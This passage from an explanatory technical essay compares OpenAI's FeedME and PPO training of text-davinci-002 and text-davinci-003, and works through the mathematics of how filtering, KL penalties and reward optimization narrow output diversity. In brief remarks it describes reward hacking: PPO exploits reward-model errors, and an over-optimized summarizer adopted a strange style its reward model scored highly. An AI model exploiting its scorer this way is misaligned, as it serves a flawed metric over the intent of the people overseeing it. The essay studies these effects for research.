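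ChatGPT, which OpenAI released within days of text-davinci-003, added to the confusion. A user found the model name "text-davinci-002-render" in the site's web requests. OpenAI had announced it trained ChatGPT with PPO, while the index listed text-davinci-002 under FeedME. Anyone who trusted the name in the requests could have concluded, wrongly, that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model after all.

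The comments under Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) show how people could use correct labels for OpenAI's models. Christiano had argued that RLHF was not very important to the commercial value of language models. A critic objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that OpenAI had made no major updates between the two.

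Christiano disagreed. He judged that text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, was only modestly different from the supervised text-davinci-002, and said he had seen head-to-head comparisons that supported this. He also thought that GPT-3.5 was significantly more capable than GPT-3 before any of this tuning, and that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if it had been trained by supervised learning on good dialogues.

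The critic doubted this because good supervised examples are hard to produce and RLHF offers finer control over what a model must not say. Another commenter warned that similar accuracy on ordinary benchmarks may reveal little about how well two models resist abuse by users.

This argument was about usefulness, not output diversity, but it depended on knowing that text-davinci-002 was a supervised model. Under the old label, the model would have counted as an RLHF model, leaving no contrast to draw. The argument is weaker evidence that janus's correction had reached people, because Christiano coauthored the InstructGPT paper and may have known about the difference all along.

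By late 2023, academic authors were distinguishing text-davinci-002 from models trained with RLHF. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) described it as "supervisedly fine-tuned" and noted that it did worse than the models with RLHF. In the study, several models summarized 100 news articles according to specific instructions, and people ranked the summaries. When the rankings were converted to a scale from 1 to 5, text-davinci-002 averaged 2.34 for overall quality, text-davinci-003 3.24 and GPT-4 3.97.

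Yet they cite the InstructGPT paper in their introduction as the reference for GPT-3.5 in general. This was reasonable, since OpenAI had published no paper on GPT-3.5, but the InstructGPT paper describes PPO on an older base model. Even with the models labeled correctly, the gap in quality between them doesn't measure what RLHF adds, because their data may differ too, as OpenAI had warned.

### Whether FeedME counts as RLHF

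Soon after ChatGPT's release, a commenter in another discussion said that people were using "RLHF" to mean either only PPO against a reward model or any reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from human reviewers. The commenter included FeedME in the broader meaning. Someone else asked how FeedME could qualify when the final model had received only supervised training.

The commenter answered that it depends on where the examples come from. Training on demonstrations people wrote is imitation. But if a model repeatedly generates many responses, people rate them, and the model trains on the best ones, each round makes highly rated behavior more common, which is the purpose of reinforcement learning. The commenter compared this to the online decision transformer, a method that researchers usually classify as reinforcement learning.

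A skeptic replied that reinforcement learning should be able to do more than copy whole successful attempts. In the skeptic's example, state s3 gives a high reward, s4 a medium one and s5 a low one. An agent has seen the sequences s2 → s3, s1 → s4 and s1 → s2 → s5. It has never reached s3 from s1, but an algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, can combine parts of these sequences and choose s1 → s2 → s3. An agent that imitates its best attempts would go from s1 to s4, because that is the best result it has seen from s1.

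However, REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, also fails on this example, so the test would group a textbook method with FeedME. The skeptic accepted that methods can be RL to different degrees, and had already rated REINFORCE as about "75% RL".

The exchange also addressed output diversity, which depends on how labelers assign the top rating. If they give it to every response above some standard, the model learns to write typical responses from that group, without favoring the best ones. But if better responses are always more likely to get the top rating, repeated rounds of training gradually narrow the model's output to the few responses labelers like most. The skeptic considered the second case much closer to reinforcement learning, and suggested that people stop arguing over the label and ask separately whether a method trains on the model's current outputs,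 whether it assigns credit to individual steps, and whether it converges on a narrow optimum.

The public descriptions of FeedME leave much of this unclear. Leike's reply suggests that text-davinci-002 learned mostly from the outputs of earlier models, which differs considerably from the repeating cycle that the first commenter described. OpenAI could still have run a slower version of that cycle from one model to the next. Under the strict definition of RLHF, FeedME doesn't qualify in either case, because the final training was supervised.

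### The dispute over OpenAI's candor

In a February 2025 post on LessWrong, a user accused OpenAI of lying about the difference between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The user had long thought the company was deceitful about other matters, such as its conversion to a for-profit business, but had not expected it to lie about research and considered this a clear example of it doing so.

A defender replied that OpenAI had never explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the model in the InstructGPT paper. Careless readers of the documentation could easily think it was. Individual researchers had corrected this mistake, but OpenAI as an organization had done little to correct it.

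The accuser thought "easily" was too weak, because many people had made the mistake, including the accuser. The accuser challenged the defender to name anyone who had avoided it between the January announcement and the model index. Leike's public clarification came later and so did not count. The accuser charged that OpenAI had lied, or at the very least been extremely misleading, for ten months of 2022, but was less sure about the period after the index. If the index did appear in late November, OpenAI left the matter unclear for slightly longer than the accuser supposed.

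There is a strong case for calling OpenAI's post misleading. It described RLHF in the main text and put the exception in a footnote, and even people who studied these models closely misunderstood how they were trained. The post's results, including those on truthfulness and toxicity, also appear to come from the research models, so customers were reading about the safety of different models from the ones they were using.

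"Lying" is harder to establish. The footnote correctly stated that the deployed models used another method, and if it was in the post from the start, OpenAI had disclosed the difference before anyone complained. janus's quotation shows only that the footnote was there by 19 November. The public record also contains no evidence that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone.

The phrase "slightly different" is hard to defend if RLHF is defined strictly, since FeedME omits the reinforcement learning. It is more reasonable under a loose definition, because both methods start from human demonstrations and use human judgments of model outputs to decide what the model should produce.

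The promised publication could have settled the dispute by describing the method properly. In June 2026, OpenAI's footnote still listed it as forthcoming, with no title or link. OpenAI may have published details elsewhere without updating the old page, but people arguing over FeedME relied on the short entry in the model index and on remarks by OpenAI's researchers.

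## How FeedME training works and how it can narrow outputs

OpenAI's model index outlines FeedME in a single line and gives none of its settings. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) expands the name as "feedback made easy". FeedME is easier than PPO in that it needs no reward model or reinforcement learning code.

### From samples to a fine-tuned model

The entry implies the following procedure:

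1. Existing models, called generator models here, write responses to a set of prompts.
2. Labelers rate the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7.
3. OpenAI keeps the responses with a 7 and leaves out the rest.
4. OpenAI adds responses that people wrote themselves.
5. OpenAI fine-tunes a model on the combined set by maximum likelihood, which means making the examples as probable as possible.

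Ouyang and colleagues also had labelers rate each response from 1 to 7, and asked them yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. Scale AI was still supplying OpenAI with human feedback in late November 2022. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison. When two contractors compared the same responses, they agreed about 73% of the time. If OpenAI collected the FeedME ratings in the same way, many of the 7s reflect one person's judgment.

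With θ for the model's adjustable parameters and D for the combined set of N examples, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ ∈ D Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the ordinary SFT loss, and only the source of the examples is new. The loss does not include the ratings, so every response rated 7 counts equally, even if it barely earned that rating, and human demonstrations count the same. Responses rated 6 or lower have no effect.

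For any one prompt, the training data follow a mixture of two distributions:

q(y | x) = α h(y | x) + (1 − α) g(y | x, rated 7)

Here h describes what people write, g describes what the generator models write, and α is the share of human demonstrations. A model that minimized the loss perfectly would reproduce q, so its outputs would be exactly as varied as its training data.

OpenAI never published the size of the dataset, the value of α, the number of rounds, how many samples it drew for each prompt, or how many times the model went through the data. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) complain more generally in *AlpacaFarm* that this kind of training is poorly understood because vendors have published too little about it.

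Even a minor setting, such as the sampling temperature, could narrow the new model's outputs. If OpenAI sampled from the generator models at a temperature of 0.5 to get cleaner responses, a token with an 80% probability against a single alternative would appear in about 94% of the samples. The new model would then learn to give that token a probability of about 94% at a temperature of 1. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this happened.

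### How filtering sharpens a distribution

Keeping only the 7s changes the mix of responses before any training takes place. If a(y) is the chance that a labeler gives response y a 7, then by Bayes' rule

p(y | rated 7) = p(y) a(y) / Σᵤ p(u) a(u)

where u runs over all the possible responses. Take a prompt with four possible answers, using invented numbers:

| Answer | Share of samples | Chance of a 7 | Share of samples that are kept | Share of the filtered set |
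|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 24% | 74% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 6% | 18% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 2% |

About a third of the samples pass the filter, and the entropy falls from 1.85 to 1.11 bits, roughly equivalent to going from 3.6 equally likely answers to 2.2. Each of the four answers sometimes received top marks from labelers, so none of them is a bad answer. The entropy falls because the answer that was already most common was also the most likely to receive top marks.

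*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows more generally that fine-tuning on samples with a positive reward pulls a model towards the original sample distribution multiplied by the reward. If samples rated 7 get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, averaging over the labelers' decisions gives the formula above.

Filtering does not always narrow the output. If labelers gave all four answers a 7 equally often, the shares would not change. If the chances in the table were reversed, from 5% for A to 60% for D, the entropy would rise slightly, to 1.89 bits. Filtering narrows the output when labelers favor what the generator models already tend to write. This is probably usual when earlier training has fitted those models to similar labelers.

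The same arithmetic applies to a trait that many different responses share, so a template can spread even if no labeler likes one particular sentence. Suppose that 30% of answers to contested questions open by saying that there is no single answer, and that labelers give a 7 to 40% of these answers and 10% of the others. Answers with the hedged opening would then make up 63% of the filtered answers to contested questions.

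Repeating the procedure compounds the effect. If every new model reproduces its filtered training set exactly, and becomes the generator for the next round with the same labelers, then after n rounds the share of an answer is proportional to p(y) a(y)ⁿ:

| Rounds | Share of answer A | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1.85 bits |
| 1 | 74% | 1.11 bits |
| 2 | 91% | 0.50 bits |
| 3 | 97% | 0.20 bits |
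| 4 | 99% | 0.08 bits |

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a related result for models that train only on samples people picked from the previous model's output. The expected reward rises each round, and its variance shrinks to zero. The text can still vary, because if a thousand stories tie for the highest reward, the model can keep writing all of them.

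The same work also covers training sets that mix in reference data, either real data or samples from an original model, which can steady the outputs. FeedME's human demonstrations could have the same effect. Suppose that half of the examples in each round are demonstrations, and that the people writing them give the four answers in the original proportions. Answer A's share then settles at about 64%, and the entropy at about 1.45 bits. The unpublished value of α could therefore determine whether repeated FeedME leads to collapse or only to a moderate preference.

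These figures also suggest that one round of filtering is not enough to explain text-davinci-002. To raise an answer from 40% to 99% in a single round, labelers would have to give it a 7 about 150 times as often as other answers. People who disagree on a quarter of comparisons are unlikely to be that selective. Either there were several rounds, or the generator models were already repetitive, or the fine-tuning itself made the model's outputs less varied than its training data.

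### Overconfidence from the fine-tuning itself

The calculations above assume that the model learns the exact proportions in its training data. In practice, the data may contain very few responses to each prompt. If only one response to a prompt survives the filter, the loss on that prompt is lowest when the model gives this response a probability of 100%, even if the generator model could have written a hundred others. Training doesn't push the model to this extreme because the model also has to fit similar prompts with different responses, and because training stops after a limited number of steps.

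In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) attribute the loss of variety in SFT to two processes. On a small dataset, the model fits the dominant patterns and neglects rare ones, so an answer with 2% of the examples may end up with much less than 2% of the probability. The model also forgets some of the breadth it acquired in its original training. They tested models from several families and found that output became narrower after SFT. They trained on public instruction datasets, so the result applies to SFT in general and doesn't depend on FeedME's filter.

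OpenAI's SFT runs show how a developer might accept this loss without noticing it. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. After the first epoch, the models assigned less and less probability to held-out responses that people had written. Yet the reward model's scores and the human ratings kept improving, so OpenAI continued training and used the reward model's scores to choose the final version.

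A labeler who reads one good response cannot tell whether the model would have written the same thing 99 times out of 100. Ratings of single responses therefore don't measure lost diversity, whereas the held-out loss penalizes a model for ruling out plausible alternatives. OpenAI has not said whether it trained the FeedME models for this long or chose the final versions in the same way.

### The first step matches reinforcement learning

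Policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms to which PPO belongs, adjust a model in the direction that raises its expected reward. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets the gradient for these methods beside the one for SFT. For a single prompt, the basic policy gradient is

∇J = E[ r(y) ∇ log p_θ(y | x) ], with y drawn from p_θ

The formula tells the algorithm to draw responses from the current model and make each one more likely in proportion to its reward r(y).

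Now let the reward be 1 for a response with a 7 and 0 for any other. The expected reward J becomes the probability that the model's response earns a 7, which can be written P₇. Every response below 7 drops out of the average, leaving

∇J = P₇ × E[ ∇ log p_θ(y | x) | y rated 7 ]

The expectation on the right is the direction in which SFT on the samples rated 7 moves the model, as long as those samples came from the model being trained. So for a single prompt, the first FeedME step on the model's own samples has the same direction as a policy-gradient step and differs only in length.

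With several prompts, the match depends on how many samples OpenAI kept for each. If it drew the same number of samples for every prompt and kept all the 7s, a prompt with a 60% success rate would supply 12 times as many examples as one with a 5% rate. This weighting reproduces the factor P₇, so the match still holds. If it kept the same number of samples for every prompt, training would follow the gradient of log P₇, because ∇ log P₇ = ∇P₇ / P₇. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives this logarithmic objective for rejection sampling, the general name for training only on accepted samples. This objective gives difficult prompts more influence than the plain policy gradient does.

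*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that train on their own correct answers, though it gives wrong answers a reward of −1. To remove the negative terms, its derivation assumes that a wrong answer's gradient is equal and opposite to a right answer's at the steps where the two answers differ.

### Where FeedME departs from reinforcement learning

The two methods differ after the first step because the model has changed and the FeedME dataset has not. In the four-answer example, FeedME training is complete when the model's probability of giving answer A reaches 74%. Raising that probability further would increase the loss on the examples of B, C and D. At 74%, about 49% of the model's responses would be rated 7, up from 32.5% at the start.

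A policy-gradient method would instead draw fresh samples from the changed model after each step. Answer A still has the best chance of a 7, so each further step would make it more likely. Without any restraint, the model would end up giving answer A every time, with a success rate of 60% and an entropy of zero. Repeated rounds of FeedME move toward the same result more slowly, but a single round stops while some variety remains.

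FeedME and REINFORCE also treat poor samples differently. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that in REINFORCE every sample can contribute according to its reward, and a poor one can have a negative weight that directly lowers its probability. In FeedME, a poor response loses probability only because the kept responses gain some, so training may do little to weaken a bad behavior that never appears in the training set.

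The samples for text-davinci-002 also came from other models, so even the first step of its training does not exactly match a policy gradient step. Training on another model's samples can teach a model responses it would hardly ever have produced, whereas filtering its own samples can only reweight responses it already writes.

FeedME has no learned reward model either. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version of rejection sampling in which a reward model chooses the best responses, whereas in FeedME people chose them. FeedME therefore can't use a score for a response that nobody has rated, which limits how much it can learn, but it also gives the model no automatic scorer to exploit. OpenAI's over-optimized summarizer could find a strange style that its reward model scored highly and use it in every summary. A FeedME model would learn a style like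 that only if it was common among the responses that labelers had given a 7.

Finally, OpenAI has not mentioned a KL penalty for FeedME. Mukobi and colleagues show why one might be useful. In their method, a model writes, for instance, 16 responses, a reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on it before the cycle repeats. They warn that training on the filtered samples alone can easily cause the distribution to collapse. Their loss therefore has a second term:

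L = KL(filtered samples ‖ p_θ) + β KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and p₀ is the original model. The first term is equivalent to ordinary SFT on the chosen responses. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the new model for giving little probability to text that was likely under the original model.

FeedME trains on a fixed dataset, which limits how far the model can drift, so it may need such a term less than a method that keeps drawing new samples. But unless OpenAI added something similar, nothing in the loss keeps the model from losing sensible responses that the base model could write but the dataset lacks.

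### The inheritance hypothesis

After Jan Leike remarked that the samples had mixed origins, a commenter under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* suggested that text-davinci-002 might only have "cloned" its attractors from RLHF models. The commenter added that the earlier models might equally have learned from human data alone or from previous rounds of FeedME.

The mathematics of SFT makes such copying easy to understand. If g is the distribution of the samples in the training set, the expected loss in bits is

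E[ −log₂ p_θ(y) ] = H(g) + KL(g ‖ p_θ), with y drawn from g

Training cannot change H(g), the entropy of the data. It can only reduce the second term, which reaches zero when the new model matches g exactly. If g is repetitive, a new model that matches it exactly is just as repetitive, even though its own training involved no reinforcement learning.

Ouyang and colleagues provide some circumstantial support, reporting that most of their comparison data came from supervised models and some from PPO models. If OpenAI took the top-rated samples from that collection, as its January 2022 footnote suggests, some of them probably came from RLHF models. As an alternative to PPO, they also suggest simply imitating "a subset of the comparison data", which closely resembles FeedME. However, the footnote predates text-davinci-002, and OpenAI may have used newer data for that model.

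The filter could also have increased the PPO models' share of the data, because labelers preferred their responses to those of the supervised models. Suppose the PPO models produced 20% of the samples and the supervised models produced the rest. If labelers rated 40% of the PPO samples a 7, but only 20% of the supervised ones, PPO samples would make up a third of the filtered set.

On the other hand, a mixture dilutes any one model's biases. Suppose half of the examples for a random-number prompt came from an RLHF model that output 97 in 70% of cases, and the other half came from models that chose uniformly among the 101 integers. A student that reproduced this mixture exactly would output 97 only about 35% of the time. It would put nearly all its probability on one answer only if almost all of its source models gave that answer, or if fine-tuning exaggerated the most common answer's share.

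The random-number results suggest that something besides filtering shaped text-davinci-002's answers. A labeler has no obvious reason to rate 97 above 41, so if OpenAI had only filtered the base model's own answers, the ranking of the integers should have stayed much the same. Instead, text-davinci-002's ranking looked unrelated to the base model's. The new ranking could have come from other models' samples, the favorite numbers of the people who wrote the demonstrations, or a side effect of training on quite different prompts, none of which requires an RLHF model.

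Another commenter thought RLHF was the more likely source of the attractors because an RLHF model learns from outputs it generates itself. If the model starts producing one ending more often, that ending makes up more of its training samples and can receive more reward. This argument is plausible, but repeated FeedME training has a slower version of the same loop. The commenter agreed that only experiments could settle the question.

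To test the hypothesis on text-davinci-002, a researcher would first need to know which models wrote the samples rated 7, how OpenAI trained each model, and what share of the final dataset each supplied. If RLHF had not influenced any of these models, either directly or through samples from earlier models, the hypothesis would be false.

If some had, the next step would be to run the bugs question, the number prompts and the edited completions on every generator model. Finding the same template in models with no RLHF in their ancestry would show that RLHF was not needed to produce it. If only the RLHF models produced it, that would favor inheritance but not prove it, since all these models may have learned from the same demonstrations and labelers' tastes.

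The dataset would help to distinguish copying from overconfidence. If 70% of the relevant examples contained one answer and text-davinci-002 gave that answer 70% of the time, the model would have matched its data. If the examples were varied but the model's answers were not, the fine-tuning step would be a more likely cause than the data.

The most direct test would be to train code-davinci-002 again, replacing the RLHF models' samples with an equal number of top-rated samples from other models. If the new model were just as repetitive, the RLHF samples could not be the main cause. Only OpenAI would have the data and models to run this test, so the second commenter proposed training new models by several methods on known data. That could show whether FeedME passes on a generator model's tendencies, but not whether it did so in text-davinci-002.

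## How PPO training works and how it can narrow outputs

In its model index, OpenAI lists text-davinci-003 under PPO and says it trained its PPO models in a similar way to those in the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues. It has not published the settings for text-davinci-003, so that paper is the closest public guide, though its models started from the original GPT-3 rather than code-davinci-002.

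### From demonstrations to a reward model

The procedure begins with SFT on responses that people wrote. Ouyang and colleagues trained their baseline SFT model on these responses for 16 epochs. PPO started from a different SFT model, which trained on them for only two epochs and also on some of GPT-3's original training data. This model's outputs probably lost less variety because its training was shorter.

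Next, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one prompt supplied between 6 and 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues kept all the comparisons for a prompt together in training, because the reward model overfitted after a single pass when they shuffled them. The reward model's loss is

loss = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) × E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

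Here r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, y_w is the response the labeler preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher than the other.

This loss gives the scores a definite scale. The difference between two scores is the predicted log odds that a labeler will prefer the first response. A difference of zero corresponds to an even split, a difference of 0.1 to 52.5% of labelers preferring the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 1 to 73%. Because only differences matter, Ouyang and colleagues could add a constant to every score without changing the scale, and they chose one that gave the human demonstrations an average score of zero.

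OpenAI used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train InstructGPT models of every size, including the 175-billion-parameter model. Larger reward models could be unstable in training.

### The PPO objective

PPO then adjusts the language model, written π, to maximize

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

In the first expectation, x is a customer's prompt, y is a response from the current model, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that response. The β term is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward for a response that the current model makes more probable than the SFT model did. Its average over the model's own responses is β times the KL divergence of π from π_SFT. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02.

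In the last term, z is text from GPT-3's original training data, and γ is 27.8. This term trains the model to keep predicting ordinary text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because PPO alone had made their models worse on several public benchmarks.

The penalty's reference model is the two-pass SFT model, not the base model, so the penalty does not restore variety that SFT has already removed.

A round of training goes as follows:

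1. The current model writes responses to a batch of 512 prompts at temperature 1.
2. The reward model scores each response, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. A value function, which is another neural network, predicts the reward. The advantage measures how far the result exceeds or falls short of that prediction.
4. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. It stops encouraging a change once a token's probability is 20% above or below its value at the time of sampling.
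5. The updated model writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

The full run used 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts. That is 500 batches, or roughly eight responses per prompt.

The 20% limit in step 4, called clipping, keeps each update small but doesn't limit how far the model can move over a whole run. If a token started at a probability of 1% and gained 20% in every batch, it would pass 90% after 25 batches.

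### The distribution that PPO aims for

If the last term is left out (γ = 0), the objective for a single prompt is

J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_SFT), with y drawn from π

A model flexible enough to represent any distribution would maximize it with

π*(y) = π_SFT(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this formula to give r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_SFT(y) + β log Z, and put that into J. The π_SFT terms cancel, leaving

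J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the one best solution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the SFT model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

For any two responses, Z cancels and

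π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_SFT(y₁) / π_SFT(y₂) ] × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

Suppose that the SFT model gives two answers the same probability. The table shows how the optimum would divide the probability between them:

| Reward difference | Labelers expected to prefer the better answer | Split at β = 1 | Split at β = 0.1 | Split at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 50.5 / 49.5 | 55 / 45 | 73 / 27 |
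| 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.5 / 47.5 | 73 / 27 | 99.3 / 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 60 / 40 | 98 / 2 | nearly 100 / 0 |

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from an OpenAI model, but they show how strongly a small β exaggerates a preference. At β = 1, the model's odds equal the labelers' odds. At β = 0.02, they equal the labelers' odds raised to the 50th power, so a slight preference becomes a near certainty.

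The difference in reward may not reflect a human preference, because reward models are never perfectly accurate and PPO optimizes for their errors as well as for real preferences. Suppose an SFT model gives equal probability to each integer from 0 to 100, and the reward model mistakenly scores one of them 0.1 higher than the rest. At β = 0.02, the optimal policy gives that integer 60% of the probability, and the entropy falls from 6.66 to 3.65 bits. PPO could narrow outputs in this way, but it can't explain the 97s from text-davinci-002, because OpenAI trained that model with FeedME.

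The formula also connects PPO to repeated FeedME. In the simplified model of FeedME without added demonstrations, n rounds of filtering produce a distribution proportional to p(y) a(y)ⁿ, where a(y) is the chance that labelers rate response y a 7. If the reward were log a(y), PPO's optimum would be proportional to π_SFT(y) a(y)^(1/β). The number of rounds would then correspond to 1/β, so a β of 1 would match one round of filtering and a β of 0.02 would match fifty.

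OpenAI's reward model learned from rankings, so its scores would not equal log a(y). The comparison therefore shows only that the two methods can apply the same kind of pressure. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) states that, in general, weighted SFT on a fixed set of samples can replace reinforcement learning with a KL penalty only when both have the same target distribution.

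In practice, a PPO model may stop well short of the optimum. With eight responses per prompt, it has few chances to find the highest-scoring answer, although what it learns on one prompt can carry over to others. The pretraining term also trains the model towards a different goal. The formula therefore describes the direction in which training shifts the probabilities better than it describes their final values.

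### Whether the KL penalty protects diversity

A reward model scores one response at a time, so the expected score for a varied set of responses is only their average, which can't be higher than the score of the best one. The KL penalty is the part of PPO's reward that can favor spreading probability across several responses.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* gives the argument for the penalty in a precise form. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the identity

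−KL(π ‖ π_SFT) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_SFT(y)

The first term on the right, H(π), is the entropy of the model's responses, so the penalty includes a direct bonus for variety. The proof shows that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimal model does too. Its conclusion is that the model cannot collapse onto a few responses.

That conclusion is too strong for language models. They give almost every token sequence some probability anyway, and a response with a probability of one in a billion is effectively absent.

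The other term in the identity also matters because it is highest for responses that are already likely under the SFT model, so it favors variety only where the SFT model's responses already vary. Suppose the SFT model gives 97 in 70% of its answers to a random-number prompt and spreads the rest over the other 100 integers. The penalty is zero if PPO leaves this distribution unchanged, while returning to an even choice would lower the reward by about 0.02 at β = 0.02, which is a small penalty on variety.

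The results from Ouyang and colleagues contain a hint that SFT can narrow a model more than PPO does. In their bias tests, the model had to choose between two sentences, such as one that called a mechanic "he" and one that used "she". They reported the entropy of this choice, which can be at most 1 bit. For the 175-billion-parameter models without an added instruction, the averages were:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining term |
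|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |

The SFT model also had the lowest entropy of the four when the prompt asked for respectful or biased language. But entropy over a choice between two fixed sentences is weak evidence of how varied a model's own writing is. These SFT models appear to be the 16-pass baselines, so the figures don't show that PPO restored entropy its starting model had lost.

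With the pretraining term, the model's entropy was nearly the same as GPT-3's, except when the prompt asked for respectful language. It was then lower, at 0.696 against GPT-3's 0.796 on Winogender and 0.243 against 0.362 on CrowS-Pairs. This fits the term's role, which is to train the model to continue ordinary text. The term may do less for the variety of responses to instructions.

In theory, a developer could get more variety by raising β, but the model would then keep more of the SFT model's bad responses. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers rated responses highest when β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poorly when it was 0 or 2. Their choice of 0.02 therefore makes sense if the aim is a single good response, but it is small enough that the optimal policy's range of outputs can be very narrow.

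OpenAI has not said which model served as the reference in text-davinci-003's KL penalty. It may have been a FeedME model, in which case the penalty would have discouraged text-davinci-003 from moving away from a distribution that might already have been repetitive.

### The theory of collapse at the optimum

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model's outputs would be varied if training reached the optimum perfectly. They call a solution multimodal if every high-reward response has a high probability, and they use the ratio formula to prove three results about when that happens.

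If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum grows exponentially with the difference in reward. With a difference of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the one with the higher reward becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. In a small experiment, they found that a model with a low β collapsed onto the response with the highest reward. With a higher β, the model covered the good responses better but also produced more bad ones.

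If two responses have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference model. In one example, a correct answer that starts out 15 times as likely as another correct answer remains 15 times as likely. This holds for any value of β, so lowering β to give the model more freedom does not make the rarer answer more likely relative to the common one.

If both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, the two responses become equally likely at exactly one value of β:

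β = (r₂ − r₁) / ( log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂) )

Here π_ref is the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a common response with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one with a reward of 1. Their log probabilities under π_ref are −4.05 and −5.95, so the optimum favors the common response when β is above 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13, and the higher-reward response when β is below that. At a β of 0.02, the higher-reward response would be about 40,000 times as likely as the common one. The two are therefore balanced only when β is near 0.13, and another pair of responses may require a different value.

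The proofs are sound, but "designed to mode collapse" covers two different cases. When rewards are unequal and β is small, training can remove variety by turning an even choice into a near certainty. When rewards are equal, the target fails to meet the definition of multimodal only because it preserves an imbalance that the reference model already had.

Equal rewards are common when an automatic check gives every correct answer to a math problem a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. In RLHF, the reward is a continuous score, so two responses rarely get exactly the same reward. The result for unequal rewards is therefore more relevant to text-davinci-003.

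GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a correction, which they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). For every response above a chosen quality threshold, it replaces the original reward with

r(z) + β( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

where z is a good response that the reference model considers likely. When this reward goes into the formula for the optimum, π_ref(y) cancels, so all the responses above the threshold become equally likely. In their summary of the work, GX-Chen and colleagues report that the change improved diversity in language models and in models that design molecules, with no loss of quality. That suggests that the usual reward causes part of the problem, and that reinforcement learning need not always narrow a model this much.

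Other researchers put more blame on the direction of the KL divergence. PPO minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), which heavily penalizes the model π for producing responses that are unlikely under the target π*, but only lightly penalizes it for missing some of the likely ones. The forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), penalizes those omissions more heavily. SFT on samples from a target minimizes the forward KL to that target, which is one way to understand FeedME's filtering.

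*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that models trained to reason lose diversity because the reverse KL concentrates them on some high-probability parts of the target distribution at the expense of others. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have focused on the reverse KL and largely neglected other divergences that might prevent this loss of diversity.

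GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from models too simple to match their target. A single bell curve cannot fit two separate peaks, so minimizing the reverse KL makes it settle on one. A flexible model can fit both peaks with either divergence. They argue that changing the divergence does not help if the target has only one peak.

The two explanations are compatible in practice. Perfect training would end at the target, but no language model gets there. With limited samples and training time, the reverse KL could lead a model to give too little probability to some good responses, even when the target is varied enough to include them.

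### Narrowing along the way

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how probabilities change during training instead of where they end. They consider a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and follows the gradient of its expected reward exactly, with no sampling errors and no KL penalty. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and aᵢ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average, then they prove that

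d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

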